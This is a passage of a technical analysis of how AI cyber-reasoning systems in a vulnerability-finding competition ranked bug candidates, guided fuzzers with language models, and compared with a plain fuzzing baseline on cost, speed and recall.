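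RoboDuck cannot have investigated 20% of such long lists throughout the final. It spent $11,500 on models during the round. If all of that had gone to investigations, it would have paid for 23,000, or about 430 for each of the 53 challenges. Either the lists were shorter than Theori expected or the cap was low. The system also stalled partway through the round.

RoboDuck left $38,500 unspent, enough for another 77,000 investigations. Unspent credits earned no points, so a looser cut-off would have made sense if time and the model providers' rate limits allowed it.

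Nearly all the money in this design goes to the agent. If RoboDuck had spent ten times as much on each score, or about a cent per report, $943 would still have covered about 8,600 reports instead of 9,300. That might have paid for a few sentences of reasoning, or for the source of the functions that call the suspicious one.

### What a low score loses

Recall is the share of real bugs that a stage keeps. For a bug to reach the scoreboard through this part of RoboDuck, a scan has to report it, the score has to be high enough, the agent has to accept it and the PoV writer has to trigger it. The overall share of bugs found is the product of the shares that survive each stage:

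found = r(scan) × r(score) × r(agent) × r(PoV)

Suppose a challenge has 10,000 reports, of which 10 are real, and eight of the real ones score in the top 20%. The agent then accepts seven of those eight, along with 5% of the false reports it investigates.

| Stage | Reports left | Real bugs left | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before scoring | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Top 20% by score | 2,000 | 8 | 0.4% |
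| Accepted by the agent | about 107 | 7 | about 7% |

Even a perfect agent and a perfect PoV writer would find at most eight of the ten bugs, or two if the scores were no better than chance. Theori's post gives no recall figure for its scores, so it is unclear where RoboDuck fell between those limits.

Investigating the top 30% instead of the top 20% would cost another $500 and could recover at most two more bugs. If the agent cost $0.25 per report, it could investigate the top 40% for the original cost of the top 20%.

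RoboDuck had some protection against missing a real bug because of one low score, since it collected reports from Infer and from two kinds of scan, each run with two models. A bug reported by two sources gets two scores, and so two chances to pass the cut-off. If each report had an 80% chance of passing and the scores were independent, at least one would pass 96% of the time. The gain is probably smaller in practice, because the same classifier scores both reports and is likely to misjudge the same code twice. Fuzzing could also find a bug that the classifier had scored too low.

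### FuzzingBrain's rubrics

According to Sheng and colleagues, FuzzingBrain's full-mode strategies ranked reachable functions by having models score how likely each was to be vulnerable, using patterns specific to C or Java. The simplest strategies used a basic ranking by one model, while the enhanced ones used several models.

The paper sets out the scoring rules in its account of XPatch, the patcher that worked without a PoV. In full mode, XPatch had a model score every reachable function from 1 to 10 against a rubric. The C rubric covered memory errors such as off-by-one mistakes, integer overflows and buffer overruns:

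| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 10 | A certain violation |
| 7–9 | Strong indicators |
| 2–6 | Weak or indirect hints |
| 1 | No evidence |

For Java, one rubric scored malicious logic, such as backdoors, data theft and kill switches, on a similar scale. Another covered unsafe deserialization, including unfiltered use of `ObjectInputStream`. The model returned a list of functions, each with a score and a short justification. XPatch dropped functions that scored below 7, kept the top five by default, and gave their source code to the patch writer.

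A rubric focuses the model on certain categories of bug, so it helps only with bugs in those categories. The malicious-logic rubric suits planted backdoors, such as one that Zhang and colleagues list in Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents. Neither Java rubric describes an infinite loop, so a model that followed them strictly would have given several of the planted bugs in PDFBox a score of 1.

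With only ten possible scores, many functions also tie. Suppose a harness reaches 400 functions and the model gives 12 of them a 9 and none a 10. XPatch keeps five of the 12, but the description of its rubrics includes no rule for breaking ties. If it chooses at random, a vulnerable function among the 12 has a 42% chance of being kept. RoboDuck rarely has this problem because its scores are probabilities, and two reports almost never get exactly the same one.

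### Inflated scores

Security researcher Caleb Gross (noperator) argued in an October 2025 talk that scoring items one at a time tends to push their scores towards the top of the scale. He gave the example of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of known flaws. More than 200 vulnerabilities had received the maximum score of 10 by that point in the year, so their scores could not be used to choose among them.

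Inflated scores harm some cut-offs more than others. Scores are calibrated if they match how often reports are real bugs, so that 80% of the reports scored 0.8 are real. If one report in 1,000 is a real bug, a calibrated classifier would score most reports close to zero. A classifier that gives most of them 0.5 is badly calibrated, but it may still rank the real bugs at the top.

RoboDuck's 20% rule depends only on the order of the reports, so the top 20% stays the same if every score rises without changing that order. XPatch's threshold of 7 is a fixed score. If the model starts giving higher scores, weak suspicions that the threshold was meant to exclude will pass it, and only the limit of five will restrict the selection.

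The 20% rule fails if the inflation is uneven. Infer's messages are short and formulaic, while a model can explain its candidates fluently. If the classifier gives candidates higher scores because of these explanations, the models' false positives could push Infer's real bugs below the cut-off. A CRS could avoid this by giving each source its own quota, but it would then investigate more reports from whichever source was worse.

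### Ranking by comparison

Gross's alternative is to have a model compare items instead of scoring them. Comparing every pair becomes impractical, because 10,000 reports make about 50 million pairs. An ordinary sorting algorithm needs far fewer comparisons, but one inconsistent answer early on can put an item in the wrong part of the list. Gross wrote a tool called Raink that has a model rank small batches:

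1. It shuffles the items and splits them into batches of about ten.
2. A model puts each batch in order.
3. The tool repeats this with new shuffles and records which items keep coming near the top.
4. It looks for a point in the combined results where relevance rises sharply, discards the items below that point, and starts again with the rest.

Each pass over 10,000 reports takes 1,000 calls. If the tool discards half the remaining reports after every ten passes, the total stays below 20,000 calls, and the model reads each report about 20 times on average. Even if that cost 20 times as much as RoboDuck's scores, it would be $200, compared with $1,000 for having the agent investigate the top 20%.

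The sharp rise also gives a cut-off that adapts to the list, unlike a fixed share or number. But comparing items gives no evidence that any of them is a bug. In a batch of ten harmless functions, one still ranks first, so a CRS would need another test to decide when to give up on a project.

Gross demonstrated the method on an update to SonicOS, the operating system of SonicWall's firewalls. The update changed about 1,500 functions and, according to a vague security notice, fixed a login bypass involving encoded session cookies. He had a model summarise the decompiled functions and rank them by relevance to the notice. He reported that this worked very well for identifying the function responsible. However, the model had a description of the bug to match functions against, which a CRS in full mode did not have.

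Gross also ranked about 2,700 software repositories and 3,000 parts of the Linux kernel as targets for research. There was no correct ranking to compare the results with, so he judged them by whether they resembled what he would have chosen, and changed the prompt when they did not. This shows that a model can quickly reproduce an expert's priorities, but it does not measure how often the top items contain bugs.

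### Weighted votes

Artiphishell and Lacrosse combined several opinions about each candidate. Zhang and colleagues report that Artiphishell used a weighted vote across its models and analysis tools, and Lacrosse a weighted vote across several models. In the simplest version, a candidate's total is

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₖvₖ

where vᵢ is 1 if source i reports the bug and 0 if it doesn't, and wᵢ is the weight of that source. Zhang and colleagues do not give the teams' weights, but probability theory suggests how to choose them. Suppose CodeQL flags 30% of vulnerable functions and 3% of harmless ones. A flag from CodeQL then makes a bug ten times more likely, relative to no bug. If a model flags 60% of vulnerable functions and 20% of harmless ones, its flag makes a bug only three times more likely.

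If the errors are independent, these factors multiply. A function that starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being vulnerable has about a 1 in 1,000 chance after a flag from CodeQL, and about 1 in 330 after flags from both CodeQL and the model. Adding the logarithms of the factors as weights has the same effect as multiplying the factors. CodeQL's weight would be log 10, about twice the model's log 3, even though the model finds twice as many of the bugs.

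Different models' errors are often correlated. For example, two models may both wrongly flag a function because it copies memory without a visible length check, and their votes then count the same mistake twice. This risk is greater for Lacrosse, whose votes all came from models, than for Artiphishell, which also had votes from tools that work differently.

Voting also ranks a bug low when only one source reports it, although such bugs are the reason to combine sources. In the invented image library, only an analyser that compares the new width limit with the buffer size might report the bug from commit C. That report gets one vote, while a harmless copy that looks dangerous gets three. A system could reserve some investigations for candidates with a single strong vote.

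Counting votes takes almost no compute once a system has its candidates, and Zhang and colleagues classify Artiphishell's filter as one that doesn't use a model. Lacrosse passed its ranked candidates to a patch writer that worked without proof of a bug. It didn't use them to write PoVs, so it had no crash test to catch a wrong vote. Before the results came out, Trail of Bits described Lacrosse as using agreement between models and a confidence algorithm to decide which patches to submit. Three of its patches counted in the final, and one of them was correct.

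### How Atlantis's agents choose

Atlantis-Multilang had no numerical ranking of this kind. Kim and colleagues describe a series of agents that each narrowed the search. The agent that read the harness gave a priority level to every function it picked out, and the one that built the call graph flagged dangerous operations. A bug candidate detection agent then examined each flagged operation in four steps:

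1. It formed a path of calls from the harness to the dangerous operation, skipping paths that the system had already analysed.
2. It listed every other function that the code on the path calls, and a model chose which of them were relevant.
3. A model decided whether the path contained a vulnerability, using a prompt with common patterns for the suspected type of bug.
4. If it did, a model went through the path one call at a time and identified the conditions that an input had to meet.

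Listing other functions gives the detection agent context that single-function scans lack. In the image library, `read_header` sets the width limit but returns before decoding starts, so it isn't on the path from `load_image` through `decode_gif` to `expand_lzw`. The agent finds `read_header` among the calls in `load_image` and can include it before deciding.

A model can still discard a vulnerable function. *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent judges a function secure, it relies on assumptions about the function's inputs, and a wrong assumption can make it miss a vulnerability. For example, an agent that assumes `expand_lzw` never receives a width above 4,096 would be right before commit C and wrong after it. A bare score or a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record the assumption, so nobody can check it when the code changes.

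The detection agent's output was more useful than a number because it showed what an input had to get past to trigger the bug. In one rehearsal example, a planted bug in Commons Compress ran a command taken from the file name stored in a gzip archive, but only if the archive's modification time was exactly 1731695077. The candidate's record marked the dangerous line and the checks leading to it, including the one on the time. The agent that wrote the input could then aim for those conditions, and after each attempt it was told which ones the input had reached.

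Each record also had a priority level, based on factors such as whether the code had changed recently. A coordinating agent scheduled duplicate attempts for high-priority candidates. It dropped steps that earlier fuzzing inputs had covered and steps without a condition to satisfy, because a model could help little with either.

Atlantis checked suspicious functions as it found them, so it did not need a complete list before choosing. RoboDuck's top 20% could not be determined until all the reports had scores, and its scans and Infer would finish at different times. Waiting for the full list would have lost points, since the value of every finding fell with time. Theori's post does not explain how RoboDuck handled this.

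Each yes-or-no decision in a series can discard real bugs, which lowers recall. If the harness reader, the sink detector, the choice of relevant functions and the final verdict each keep 90% of the real bugs that reach it, only 66% get through all four. Atlantis could tolerate this loss because its fuzzers and single-language modules searched the same project by other means.

### How often the models' judgements were right

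The SARIF reports in the final provide a small test of whether models can tell real bugs from false reports. BugBuster and Artiphishell relied mainly on a model's verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that BugBuster judged ten of the 13 reports correctly and Artiphishell judged nine correctly. A system that accepted every report as real would have judged eight correctly. With so few reports, these results are weak evidence that the models did better than accepting every report.

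The test was also much easier than filtering a list of candidates, because eight of the 13 reports were true. A judge that accepts 90% of true reports and 30% of false ones would get about 11 of the 13 right. On a list of 10,000 reports, ten of them true, it would accept nine true reports and about 3,000 false ones.

Gondar, a later Java system from Team Atlanta, gives an indirect measure of a filter's recall, because it filters dangerous operations before its agents try to reach and exploit them. The team's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* reports that Gondar exploited 35 of the 46 vulnerabilities in its benchmark that Jazzer alone missed. If the agents worked only on operations that passed the filter, the filter must have kept at least 76% of those vulnerabilities. The method does not depend on an expensive model, since the cheapest version, which used the small model GPT-5-nano and cost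 $182 in total, exploited 27 vulnerabilities across the whole benchmark.

These results do not show which ranking method was best. Zhang and colleagues did not run an ablation study, in which they would have moved the teams' techniques onto one platform and measured what each contributed, because they considered it too expensive in model use and engineering work. So far, the arguments above favor log-probabilities over rubrics or votes, but no direct comparison supports them.

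### Buttercup's case against a separate ranking

Buttercup's agent gathered context from the code, identified possible vulnerabilities without a list of candidates to rank, and wrote inputs to test for them. Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025) explains that the system was designed to break the problem into parts and use the best technique for each. Conventional analysis worked better for some parts and language models for others, and the designers warned against expecting models to do things they aren't good at.

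The slides do not apply this principle to candidate ranking in particular, but it fits Buttercup's design. A computer can determine exactly whether an input crashes the harness, but a model can easily misjudge whether a report is likely to be real, and wrongly rejecting a real one can end the search for that bug before anyone has tested it. Leaving out the ranking removes one limit on recall. The agent can also learn from a failed input that its assumption about a function was wrong, which a classifier that outputs a single token cannot do.

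Testing suspicions this way is expensive. Trail of Bits calls the vulnerability-discovery task its most expensive use of models for generating inputs, because the agent has to explore the code thoroughly. If an attempt to write a PoV cost $5, attempting one for each of RoboDuck's 2,000 top reports would cost $10,000. Having the agent check each report first, at $0.50 each, and attempting PoVs only for the 107 it accepts would cost about $1,535. A system with a long list of mostly false reports therefore needs a filter. Buttercup avoided this expense by not producing such a list, but its agent had to find its own starting points in the code.

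RoboDuck also used its bug candidates to assess SARIF reports and to submit patches. It initially judged a report incorrect if no candidate matched, so a gap in the list could produce a wrong verdict. Buttercup endorsed a SARIF report only when it had a matching PoV, and it gave one verdict in the whole round, which was correct. Buttercup also never submitted a patch without a PoV. RoboDuck's candidates let it seek points for patches without one, and Trail of Bits understood that Theori allowed up to two unproven patches for each one backed by a PoV.

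## Sending models to code the fuzzers had not reached

RoboDuck's scores and FuzzingBrain's rubrics directed effort to code that a model rated as suspicious. Four finalists also ran the fuzzers, checked which code no input had reached, and had a model write inputs to reach it. This method favours code that is hard to reach, whether or not it is faulty.

According to Zhang and colleagues, six teams used models to write seeds, but BugBuster and Lacrosse used those seeds only as starting inputs for the fuzzers. Buttercup, RoboDuck, Atlantis and Artiphishell used models again when the fuzzers stalled.

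Youngjoong Kim writes in *Branch Flipper* that fuzzers stall because the number of paths they can explore through random changes falls exponentially as branches nest more deeply. Coverage feedback helps only when partly correct input makes more code run. If a program checks a file's first four bytes one at a time, each correct byte makes more code run, and the fuzzer needs about 1,000 attempts. If the program compares all four at once, as the Jenkins backdoor does with its hash, a blind search needs about 4.3 billion.

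Team Atlanta concluded that running Jazzer on a larger scale would not be enough for Java, because random changes could not produce the structured inputs needed to trigger the hard vulnerabilities.

### How Branch Flipper works

Branch Flipper is the part of RoboDuck that deals with stalled fuzzers. It works in a loop:

1. An agent uses coverage data to find a large piece of code that no input has run.
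2. It reads the code where execution stops short of that piece, to find the condition that the inputs so far have failed.
3. It writes a Python script that produces an input meant to satisfy the condition.
4. RoboDuck runs the harness on the input and measures coverage again. If the input reaches new code, the fuzzers have a new seed to alter.

Starting with large pieces of unreached code makes sense because one good input may let the fuzzers reach hundreds of functions. Most teams had the model write a script to generate the input, which let it use library functions for work that models do badly by hand, such as compressing data.

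Theori reports that the agent commonly reached new code even when the fuzzers had started from good seeds and their coverage had levelled off. Theori doesn't say how much new code the agent reached, which could range from the code for one more error message to an entire decoder.

### An example with a checksum

In the invented image library, `decode_png` calls `inflate_rows` to unpack the pixels. Suppose `decode_png` first calculates a 32-bit checksum of the compressed data, compares it with four bytes stored in the file, and returns early if they differ. The fuzzer has no valid PNG file to start from. A random change has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of making the two values match, so at 5,000 runs a second, one processor core would need about ten days on average, far longer than the six hours a delta challenge lasted.

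The coverage record shows that `decode_png` has run as far as the comparison and that `inflate_rows` has never run. A model that reads the code can recognise the checksum as the standard CRC-32. It can then write a script that compresses a few rows of pixels, calculates their checksum with a library function and writes both to a file. When the system runs the harness on that file, `inflate_rows` appears in the coverage.

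But the fuzzer then alters the file, and almost any change to the compressed data makes the checksum wrong again. Some fuzzers track the values in a comparison and could copy the right checksum into the file, but they would have to do this after every change. The model's seed may therefore test `inflate_rows` on only one set of pixels, when a different set is needed to trigger the bug.

A script that recalculates the checksum for every new input solves this problem. Zhang and colleagues credit only Atlantis with using models to write such generators and mutators (programs that alter existing inputs). Its DeepGenerator tool ran model-written scripts in a loop and sent the results to the running fuzzers. Another agent rated the scripts by measures such as coverage and error rate, then wrote better ones.

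RoboDuck's PoV agents had a similar tool, which Theori calls an input encoder. It is a Python function that turns meaningful values, such as a user name and a password, into the bytes that a harness expects. An agent tested the encoder separately, and RoboDuck saved it for later attempts on the same harness. For the image library, the encoder could take rows of pixels and add the checksum, so the agent would only have to choose the pixels.

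The competing systems and the researchers' fuzzers both missed two vulnerabilities planted in curl, one behind a series of XOR and shift operations and the other behind AES encryption and Base64 encoding. Zhang and colleagues blame errors that build up when a model works through several transformations, and suggest having tools check the intermediate results.

### How the systems chose the next target

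Zhang and colleagues summarise how the four systems chose what to work on:

| System | Next target | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDuck | Functions at the edge of coverage | Scripts |
| Buttercup | Functions at the edge of coverage | Scripts |
| Atlantis | Inputs on which a fuzzer was stuck | Inputs, scripts, generators and mutators |
| Artiphishell | The model's own pick | Scripts and grammars |

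According to Trail of Bits, Buttercup had an "init" task that wrote the first seeds for a harness and an "explore" task that then tried to increase the coverage of one target function. In both, the model gathered context from the codebase before it wrote anything. Because the challenges had deadlines, the team designed this process to bring each harness as quickly as possible to the point where coverage levels off.

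If a fuzzer had produced no new seeds for two minutes, Atlantis-C treated it as stuck and gave a recent seed to a model. According to Kim and colleagues, the model also received the call stack, a trace of the source lines that ran, the current coverage, and the values of variables at the start and end of the deepest function reached.

This method doesn't require a map of the code beyond the obstacle, so it can work where a function pointer leaves a gap in the call graph. But a recent seed may have stopped somewhere unimportant, such as an error handler. Late in a run, fuzzers also tend to go longer than two minutes between new seeds, so most of them would count as stuck under this test. Kim and colleagues say the model's changes triggered new branches, but they give no numbers.

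Artiphishell left the choice to the model. Its Grammar Guy tool also used coverage, revising its grammars after analysing the code paths that earlier inputs had missed, according to interviews that Trail of Bits summarised before the results came out. A grammar can generate any number of well-formed inputs, so it gives the fuzzers more inputs to try than a single seed does. OpenSSF now lists the grammar tool as a separate package, so someone could run the same fuzzer with and without it.

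Shellphish was also the only team to have models change what the fuzzer counted as progress. The models added annotations to the program in the style of IJON, a research tool that lets a person mark values for the fuzzer to track. If a bug in the image library appeared only after 50 consecutive identical rows, for example, the same code would handle the first row and the fiftieth, so ordinary coverage would show no progress. An annotation on the row counter would make the fuzzer keep an input that reached 20 rows and build on it.

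### Hard to reach and likely to be faulty

A large piece of code that the fuzzers haven't reached may be unreachable from the harness. In the image library, `save_image` and `write_rows` never run because the harness doesn't call them. In a project like Wireshark, much of the code that one harness has not run probably belongs to protocols it doesn't test. The system can't use coverage alone to distinguish these cases from code blocked by a failed checksum, so it needs a call graph to avoid wasting model calls on unreachable code.

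Even when the model writes an input that reaches new code, most of that code has no vulnerability. The full-mode projects had roughly one planted vulnerability per 10,000 functions, so an input that reaches 500 new functions has about a 5% chance of reaching one, and the fuzzer still has to trigger it.

A system that looks only for unreached code also skips faulty code that has already run. In Kim and colleagues' test on Java vulnerabilities, such a system would have skipped 16 of the 27 cases the fuzzers missed, because the fuzzers had reached the dangerous code without exposing the flaw. Ranking code by suspicion could still have selected all 27.

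Targeting code the fuzzers have not reached has two advantages over targeting code that a model has flagged as suspicious. The system can measure within seconds whether an attempt reached the code, whereas it may make many attempts to trigger a bug that doesn't exist before giving up. The new seeds also help the fuzzer find bugs that no model flagged.

Sometimes a bug stops the fuzzer from reaching new code, rather than a condition it can't satisfy. In PDFBox, one planted vulnerability made the program time out early, and the fuzzer kept hitting it instead of reaching two deeper ones. Zhang and colleagues note that no system tried temporarily patching the shallow bug. A better seed might have avoided the timeout, but the fuzzer's changes to that seed could easily have triggered it again.

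Most systems combined the two approaches to some extent. Five passed their PoV agents' inputs to the fuzzers, including failed attempts. An input that reaches a suspicious function without crashing it is a useful seed, and Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer turn one into a crash before the PoV agent could.

*Execution-State-Aware LLM Reasoning for Automated Proof-of-Vulnerability Generation* (2026) describes *DrillAgent*, a later system that applies the feedback loop to PoV writing. It runs the model's input, finds the branch conditions that kept the input from reaching the suspected bug, and describes them in plain language for the next attempt.

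### Directed fuzzing

Directed fuzzing aims at chosen code by favouring inputs that seem to be getting closer to it, without a model writing the inputs. Zhang and colleagues found it in only two systems, Atlantis and BugBuster.

Team Atlanta built Bullseye, a directed fuzzer for C, by modifying the widely used fuzzer AFL++. In full mode, Bullseye targeted the location in a SARIF report, so it had no target in challenges without a report. In delta mode, a model chose one representative line from each block of changes, preferring added lines that were likely to contain new logic.

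Bullseye first drew a graph of the possible jumps and calls between the program's basic blocks, which are runs of instructions without a branch. It then gave each block a distance score based on closeness centrality. For a block v in a graph of N blocks, the standard definition is

C(v) = (N − 1) / Σ d(v, u)

where d(v, u) is the number of steps on the shortest path from v to another block u, and the sum covers every other block. A block with short paths to the rest of the graph scores high. Bullseye's version favoured blocks close to the target, but Kim and colleagues don't give the exact formula.

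The input that gets closest to the target is not always the best one to alter. One input may stop two steps away at a check it cannot pass, while another stops six steps away on an open route. A fuzzer guided only by distance keeps altering the first. Bullseye therefore also marked a fixed set of landmarks across the program and counted how many each input reached. It made more attempts with inputs that were close to the target or reached many landmarks, so that it would explore several routes.

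A fuzzer can still be aimed at the wrong target. If it is aimed at the line that commit C changes in `read_header`, almost any image will reach that line, and the fuzzer then has no guidance towards the overflow in `expand_lzw`.

BugBuster's program slicing was simpler than Bullseye because it only limited coverage feedback to the paths that led to sinks. It used LLVM for C and the analysis library WALA for Java. If the sink is in `expand_lzw`, the fuzzer does not keep an input just for reaching a new part of `decode_png`. Bullseye instead changed how much effort each input received.

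Kim and colleagues compared Bullseye with ordinary AFL++ on 11 targets from the competition's preparation rounds, with five nine-hour runs of each. Bullseye triggered the vulnerability sooner on average for seven targets and found more unique crashes for nine. If the two fuzzers were equally fast, Bullseye would still win on seven or more targets about 27% of the time. Its lead in unique crashes is clearer, but several "unique" crashes can come from one bug. On one libtiff target, both fuzzers averaged more than 400 unique crashes.

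Nine of the targets were easy, and both fuzzers took under 15 minutes on average to trigger the vulnerabilities. Bullseye did better on the two hard ones. It triggered a libtiff vulnerability in four of five runs, after 3.2 hours on average, while AFL++ never did. Each fuzzer triggered a libexif vulnerability in three runs, but Bullseye took 67 minutes on average and AFL++ took three hours. Directed fuzzing should help most on hard targets like these, but two are too few to show how often it does.

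Later research tries to guide directed fuzzers better. *Locus* (2025) argues that branches alone often fail to show progress towards a target, and has an agent write conditions for the intermediate states an input should pass through. *Beyond Imprecise Distance Metrics* (2025) has a model predict the chain of calls leading to the vulnerability. The paper reports that this method triggered vulnerabilities in real programs 2.13 to 3.14 times faster than the fuzzers it was compared with, in experiments that used 58.4 processor-years.

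### Directed fuzzing in the final

Neither Atlantis nor BugBuster found a delta-mode bug that all the other systems had missed, although delta mode should have suited directed fuzzing because the diff supplied a target. Zhang and colleagues therefore give the models' reasoning most of the credit in that mode.

The result shows that nobody needed directed fuzzing to find any of the delta-mode bugs that the finalists found. It is much weaker evidence that the technique was useless, because a bug counted only if five other systems had all missed it. If each of the five had an independent 40% chance of finding a given bug, all five would miss it only about 8% of the time. At that rate, if directed fuzzing had led to ten finds, there would be a 44% chance that none was unique.

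The comparison also leaves out speed, although earlier PoVs earned more points. Directed fuzzing may have helped BugBuster find bugs that other teams found with models, since BugBuster had no agent writing PoVs. Atlantis ran many other methods on the same code, so even a bug that only Atlantis found would have been hard to credit to directed fuzzing. Rerunning the same challenges with directed fuzzing turned off in each system would give a much clearer answer.

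## What the final's results show about these methods

In a study published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026, Zhang and colleagues ran a simpler search that involved no choice of where to look. If that choice decided what a system found, this search should have found much less. They ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, with shared inputs, on the harnesses that could trigger the final's 63 planted vulnerabilities. Each harness got 16 processor cores for up to six hours. The researchers ran everything three times and counted a vulnerability as found if any run triggered it.

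This baseline used no language model, call graph or list of suspects, and it found 34 of the 63 vulnerabilities (54%). It found 30 of the 40 in C (75%) but only 4 of the 23 in Java (17%).

The organisers deliberately made some of these bugs easy to find. According to their documents, several projects, including shadowsocks-libev, were meant to test patching and the removal of duplicates, so the baseline would probably have done worse on bugs chosen for their difficulty. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the baseline could have found more bugs with longer runs, another fuzzer or the teams' private seed collections.

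The baseline also had a hint that no CRS received, because it ran only on harnesses known to reach a planted bug. But a team could have afforded to fuzz every harness without that hint. Three six-hour runs on 16 cores take 288 core-hours per harness, or about 225,000 core-hours for the roughly 780 pairs of challenge and harness in the final. At about seven cents per core-hour, the price implied by Team Atlanta's plan, this would have cost around $15,000 of the $85,000 cloud budget, not counting builds and storage. A team could therefore have found most of the planted C bugs without choosing which functions to search.

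### The bugs that fuzzing missed

The competing systems found 22 of the 29 vulnerabilities that the baseline missed, eight in C and 14 in Java. Fifteen of the 22 were in delta challenges. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the systems are good at finding a bug when a diff shows roughly where it is.

Whether 15 of 22 is a high share depends on how many of the 29 vulnerabilities were in delta mode. The study doesn't give that number, but it can be worked out from what the study reports about individual vulnerabilities. The systems missed seven of the 29. Two of these were C bugs in curl's delta challenges. The other five were Java bugs, which must have been in full mode because at least one system found each of the ten Java bugs in delta mode.

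| Mode | Planted | Found by plain fuzzing | Missed by plain fuzzing | Of those missed, found by a system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 33 | 21 | 12 | 7 (58%) |
| Delta | 30 | 13 | 17 | 15 (88%) |
| Both | 63 | 34 | 29 | 22 (76%) |

Delta bugs made up 59% of the bugs that fuzzing missed and 68% of those the systems then found, a small difference. The success rates differ more: the systems found 88% of the delta bugs that fuzzing missed and 58% of the full-mode ones, as one would expect if the diff helped. But the samples are small, and a gap at least this large in favour of delta mode would occur by chance about 8% of the time even if the mode made no difference. Most of the five full-mode misses also probably came from a single PDFBox harness that had its own problems.

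Finding the right code was often only part of the difficulty. Zhang and colleagues describe 12 of the 22 bugs as needing an input that had a complicated format or met an awkward condition. One was in POI's handling of Excel files, and another needed a PDF with an embedded form. Others required inputs involving URL encoding, Unicode normalisation, zlib compression or a chain of symbolic links. Even a fuzzer aimed at the right line would have struggled with many of these, whereas a model could read the code and write a suitable input.

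Ten of those 12 were in delta challenges, where the systems were told which code to search and also had a model that could write the input. The results don't show how much each advantage helped. The best evidence that models helped comes from FuzzingBrain, which used only ordinary fuzzing and model-written inputs and found several bugs that the baseline missed.

### Comparing the teams

The table lists the number of vulnerabilities each team found, from Kim and colleagues, beside the PoV points that Zhang and colleagues report for each language. A PoV earned one point plus the fraction of the challenge's time that remained, so a team's average points per find, before the accuracy multiplier, show how quickly it worked. The last column uses that average to estimate how much of the time had passed, on average, when the team found a vulnerability.

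| Team | Found | PoV points in C | PoV points in Java | Time used at the average find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 52.6 | 27.0 | 15% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 49.1 | 21.1 | 28% |
| Theori | 34 | 22.7 | 31.6 | 29% |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 31.0 | 21.3 | 13% |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 22.6 | 29.7 | 4% |
| Shellphish | 28 | 31.4 | 16.5 | 29% |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 32% |

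42-b3yond-6ug found nearly as many vulnerabilities as Team Atlanta, although it searched mainly by conventional fuzzing and spent about $1,100 on models, compared with Team Atlanta's $29,400. Theori's system had the most explicit ranking of bug candidates but found fewer vulnerabilities than either. At face value, these results suggest that ranking code was a poor use of effort.

The split by language fits the fuzzing baseline better than it fits that conclusion. 42-b3yond-6ug got most of its points in C, where plain fuzzing finds three quarters of the planted bugs, so choosing targets well can add little. Theori and the team behind FuzzingBrain led in Java, where plain fuzzing finds hardly anything. Both had models pick out suspicious code and write inputs for it.

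Even so, 42-b3yond-6ug scored 21.1 points in Java. Each find earned at most two points, so the team made at least 11, while the baseline triggered only four planted Java bugs. Some of the others may have been bugs that nobody planted. Zhang and colleagues count 25 of these across all teams, more than the 18 DARPA announced, and 15 were in Java. Nearly all of the 15 made the program run out of memory or overflow its stack, which a fuzzer can often cause with a large number or deeply nested data.

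The totals therefore mix planted and unplanted bugs. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* lists six zero-days (previously unknown flaws) among the team's 28 finds, which means the team found 22 of the 63 planted bugs. The percentages that Kim and colleagues calculate out of 70, such as 61% for Team Atlanta and 59% for 42-b3yond-6ug, don't really measure the share of any one set of bugs that a team found.

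Trail of Bits argued that spending on language models was worthwhile, since the two top-scoring teams had spent the most on them. That pattern holds for the overall score, most of which came from patches and bundles, but not for discovery, where the team that ranked second spent the second-least on models. Some of the spending may also be a result of success instead of a cause, because a system that keeps running all week spends more than one that crashes on the third day.

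Dividing total spending, including cloud costs, by vulnerabilities found gives about $940 each for Theori, $970 for 42-b3yond-6ug and $2,400 for Team Atlanta. Fuzzing with little help from models cost little in model credits but was not noticeably cheaper overall than Theori's approach.

Choosing targets well may have helped most with speed. FuzzingBrain's average find came after about 4% of the available time, or 15 minutes of a six-hour challenge. 42-b3yond-6ug's came after 28%, or an hour and 40 minutes. Theori's RoboDuck was just as slow as 42-b3yond-6ug's system despite its model-led search, possibly because it had to scan, score and investigate a candidate before it tried to write a PoV. These averages cover only the bugs each team found, so a system that found the easy bugs quickly and missed the hard ones would look faster than one that found both.

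### Failures that distort the comparison

The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits stopped gaining points after the third phase and Theori after the fourth.

The study's list of vulnerabilities can be used to estimate how many bugs the teams missed because of this. According to the list, the organisers released 47 of the 63 planted bugs in the first two phases, seven in the third and nine after that. Trail of Bits could have missed all of the last nine, and Theori eight of them. If Theori had found those eight, it would have reached 42, level with the top two. One passage in the study places some of the fuzzer-friendly projects in later phases than the list does. If that passage is right, the teams could have missed more.

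The suspected cause, a Wireshark challenge whose compiled harnesses took up about a terabyte, is also uncertain. An earlier version of the study gives 455 MB per harness, or about 21 GB for all 47. One copy of that size shouldn't fill a server's disk, but several might, since many systems compiled a project repeatedly for different fuzzers and sanitizers.

Theori's system, RoboDuck, also apparently spent money and machine time on challenges that had already closed. In its logs from the third phase, models were still working on challenges from the first. Lacrosse's main scheduling machine ran out of memory, and the system's only output was more than 1,200 PoVs for a single vulnerability.

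The winner, Team Atlanta, also missed chances to find bugs. Its system, Atlantis, failed on both challenges based on Apache POI, doing no recorded work while regularly signaling that it was running. Those challenges contained seven planted bugs, nearly a third of all those planted in Java. Without this failure, the team might have found up to 50 vulnerabilities, so its total, like Theori's, is a poor guide to its methods.

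The teams also had different rules for what to submit. All 43 of Team Atlanta's counted PoVs were accurate, but only 34 of Theori's 55 were. Theori submitted more readily, which may have earned it some finds that a stricter system would have held back.

42-b3yond-6ug's submission fault, by contrast, mainly affected its patches. Its count of 41 vulnerabilities may therefore reflect what its search could find more closely than the counts of the teams around it reflect theirs. If so, the comparison favors fuzzing more than it would have if every system had kept running.

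### Results by module in Atlantis

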